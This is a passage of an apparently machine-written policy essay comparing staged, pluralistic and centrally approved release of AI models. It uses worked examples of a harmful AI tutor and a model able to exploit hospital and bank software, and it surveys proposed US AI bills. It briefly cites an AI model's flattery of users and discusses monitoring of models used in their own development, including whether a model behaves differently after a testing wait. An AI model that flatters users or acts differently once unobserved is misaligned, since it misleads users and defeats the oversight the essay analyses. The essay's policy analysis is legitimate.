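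A buffer is useful only if someone knows what has to be ready before it ends. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which cites Toner, suggests measuring how vulnerable a country is, how well it could respond to a shock and how well it is adapting. Possible indicators include how quickly organisations install security fixes and the size of the country's medical stockpiles. A government could use such indicators to decide when to allow wider release of a model, for example once 90% of hospitals had installed the relevant fixes. The buffer might still end sooner if another developer released an equally capable model.

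### Are 60 to 90 days long enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a developer with a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it internally to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

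A wait of this length would catch some faults and miss others. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within three days. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened and reported it to Services Australia after 83 days. A 60-day wait that began on the day of the breach would have ended with OpenAI aware of it but Services Australia not yet told. A 90-day wait would have ended a week after the report. Neither would reveal a harm like the tutor's, which takes a school year to measure.

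More testing can partly make up for a short wait. If a company ran three million monitored tasks without a serious lapse, the rate would be below about one in a million by the rule of three. But if the model then performed a hundred million tasks while building its successor, there could still be up to about a hundred serious lapses. The calculation assumes that monitors would recognise a lapse and that the model behaves the same way during and after the wait.

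The slowdown from a 90-day wait depends on how much other work can continue. If a new generation of models takes six months and the wait holds up everything, each generation will take nine months and progress will slow by a third. In practice, staff could carry on with older models, so the slowdown would probably be smaller.

Ninety days therefore seems long enough to repeat the company's tests, search its logs and let outsiders challenge its conclusions, but it is too short to establish that a model is safe. The wait can stop a company from going ahead only if someone specifies in advance which findings would extend it. A government with the power to block training could enforce those terms. A bill announced by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own.

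### Turning variety into evidence

The political economist Elinor Ostrom made a general case for pluralism in *Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change* (2010). She argued that bodies at several levels can try different strategies for a problem and learn which work, instead of waiting for one global solution. Pluralism also keeps alternatives available if a popular choice turns out badly.

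Variety provides evidence only when the results are comparable. Gandhi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their framework on Australia. They found a useful international index of health security with detailed scores, but no equivalent for cybersecurity. Without comparable scores from other countries or an agreed target, they could not easily tell whether Australia was well enough prepared. School districts that each write their own test would have the same problem.

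Districts also have to report when nothing went wrong, or the loudest complaints will decide which product looks worst.

Pluralistic deployment has to limit the number of policies so that each can be studied. If fifty districts each choose a different AI policy, there is only one example of each, but if they agree on two policies and draw lots, there are 25. In the tutor trial, every extra version needs about 52 more schools, so even a thousand schools could compare at most 19 versions, including "no tutor". Districts therefore have to give up some of the freedom that makes decentralised deployment attractive.

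Small districts would find this expensive. Suppose a common test costs $10 per pupil and each district needs a part-time data coordinator at $40,000 a year. A district with 50,000 pupils would pay about $11 per pupil, while one with 500 would pay $90. A small district also has little power to make a supplier hand over usage records. A state could pay for one coordinator to serve many districts and negotiate a single contract for the data. No district would then need to be large enough for its own trial, because 52 districts with two schools each could supply the 104 schools in the tutor example.

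### The case for central approval

Local freedom protects people less when a model released far away can harm them. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for national rules, with binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), argued that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, called independent monitors inside AI companies a promising idea but wanted a law to require them of every company.

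Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act the day before. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

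| Bill | Condition for release | Who tests | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent organisations | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | The least prescriptive |

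The SAFE AI Act covers the widest range of dangers, since its evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. That is more than a third of the four years in which, according to Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the coding at the leading AI companies.

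None of these bills would override stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy welcomes the room it leaves for Utah. This approach would combine a central minimum with some pluralism. Earlier proposals would have made the rules more uniform. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state law on three specific functions while leaving states free to regulate deployment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a separate bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create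 a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Central rules can also make mistakes easier to reverse. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Rep. Lieu announced, would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems, report incidents and preserve the records investigators need. It would help with harms from models the developer still controls, but not with copies other people have downloaded.

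### What a central approver can get wrong

An approver depends on its tests, but Gandhi and colleagues point out that tests of a model's abilities before release predict risk poorly, because the risk also depends on who uses the model and how. The approver will also learn more from approving dangerous models than from rejecting safe ones. Suppose it examines 200 models, ten of which are dangerous. Its tests catch eight of the ten but wrongly fail 19 of the 190 safe models. The approver may discover its two wrong approvals once people use those models. The 19 safe models it rejects are never released, so it may never discover those errors and may come to think its tests are better than they are. It could find some of these errors by allowing closely supervised trials of models that narrowly fail.

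Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call *regulatory capture*. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used this term for Amodei's November plan. Licences can protect established companies, because start-ups may not be able to afford the tests. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by exempting small developers. In July's FRONTIER Act, the duty to commission annual audits applied only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

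Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping its rules weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim added that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than under existing law. The two criticisms concern different proposals, so both could be right. They suggest judging a rule by what it requires, whoever supports it, and publishing the regulator's reasons so that outsiders can check them.

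### One project for the world

Some proposals would centralise development itself. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international institution to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. This would remove the pressure to release a model before a rival does, and let the institution pause development for as long as its safety research needed.

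Centralised deployment would also make everyone depend on one institution's judgement. The research organisation Forethought considered a narrower version in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It was uncertain how a single project would affect racing between countries, and leaned against the idea largely because such a project could concentrate so much power. Whoever controlled it would have the most capable AI, and no rival could check how they used it.

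How much variety helps depends on whether people could survive a failure. Suppose each developer's safety method has a 10% chance of failing because of a serious hidden flaw. With four developers whose methods fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 34%. If the failure is limited, the other developers can learn from it and offer an alternative. If it is a permanent catastrophe, having four developers instead of one more than triples the danger. A single project could keep some variety by funding separate teams to attack each other's safety methods, but someone outside the project would have to make sure its leaders listened to the teams.

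### Choosing for an AI tutor

The ministry's 104-school trial exposes 5,200 pupils to the tutor that weakens unaided skill. Results take about 15 months, allowing a school year for the trial and three months for marking and analysis. But if the tutor had improved unaided skill, the other 994,800 pupils would have missed a year of that benefit.

In a wide pluralistic rollout, schools might draw lots so that 400,000 pupils get the original tutor, 400,000 get a version that only gives hints, and 200,000 get neither. Results would take just as long, because the trial would still have to measure a full year's learning, and 77 times as many pupils would suffer the loss. But the ministry could detect effects smaller than 0.02 SD and find out which pupils lose most. If the hints version proved harmless, schools could switch to it straight away.

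If the ministry approves the tutor for everyone because homework marks rose, all million pupils lose 0.1 SD. That is about half the fall in Norway's reading scores between 2018 and 2022, which researchers still struggle to explain. With no pupils left without the tutor for comparison, the ministry could easily blame the loss on something else. If it refuses the tutor, the tutor harms no pupils at school, but nobody learns that a different version would have worked. Pupils can also still use other chatbots at home.

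The best choice here is to start small and add 52 schools that use the hints version. This exposes no extra pupils to the harmful tutor and gives the ministry a tested replacement. A wide pluralistic rollout is second best, and central approval without a trial is worst. Holding the trial before the purchase matters more than who decides, since either a ministry or a group of districts could run it. Where most schools have already bought a tutor, it is too late to start small, and the best remaining option is to compare versions among existing users.

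### Choosing for a model that could aid cyberattacks

Now suppose a model can find and exploit serious flaws in software that hospitals and banks use. Testers can establish this by asking the model to break into copies of the software on isolated computers. One success is enough, so they don't need a control group or a school year. Wide use would therefore add little useful evidence while putting many more people at risk. If nine countries restrict the model and a tenth lets anyone use it, attackers can use it against hospitals in all ten.

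Staged release still helps, because it gives defenders time. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers fix 5% of the remaining ones each week. A 90-day buffer would leave about 510 flaws open to attackers, six months about 260, and a year about 70. If repairs went at a tenth of that speed, 770 would remain after a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice in December 2026. They announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards. Since two companies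 found such weaknesses separately, others may as well, and nobody knows how long the buffer will last.

The ranking therefore changes. The best arrangement is now a central authority that can stop any developer in its territory from releasing the model widely while defenders get early access. Voluntary staging comes second, because it fails as soon as one developer refuses to take part. Letting each country or company decide for itself comes last, although having many different organisations look for flaws and fix them is still useful. A national authority can't bind foreign developers, so defenders have to work quickly even under the best arrangement.

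The authority could also abuse its position by keeping some of the flaws secret and using them for spying, which would leave its own hospitals exposed to anyone else who found them. A law could require it to report every flaw to the software's maintainers by a fixed date and let independent auditors check that it did.
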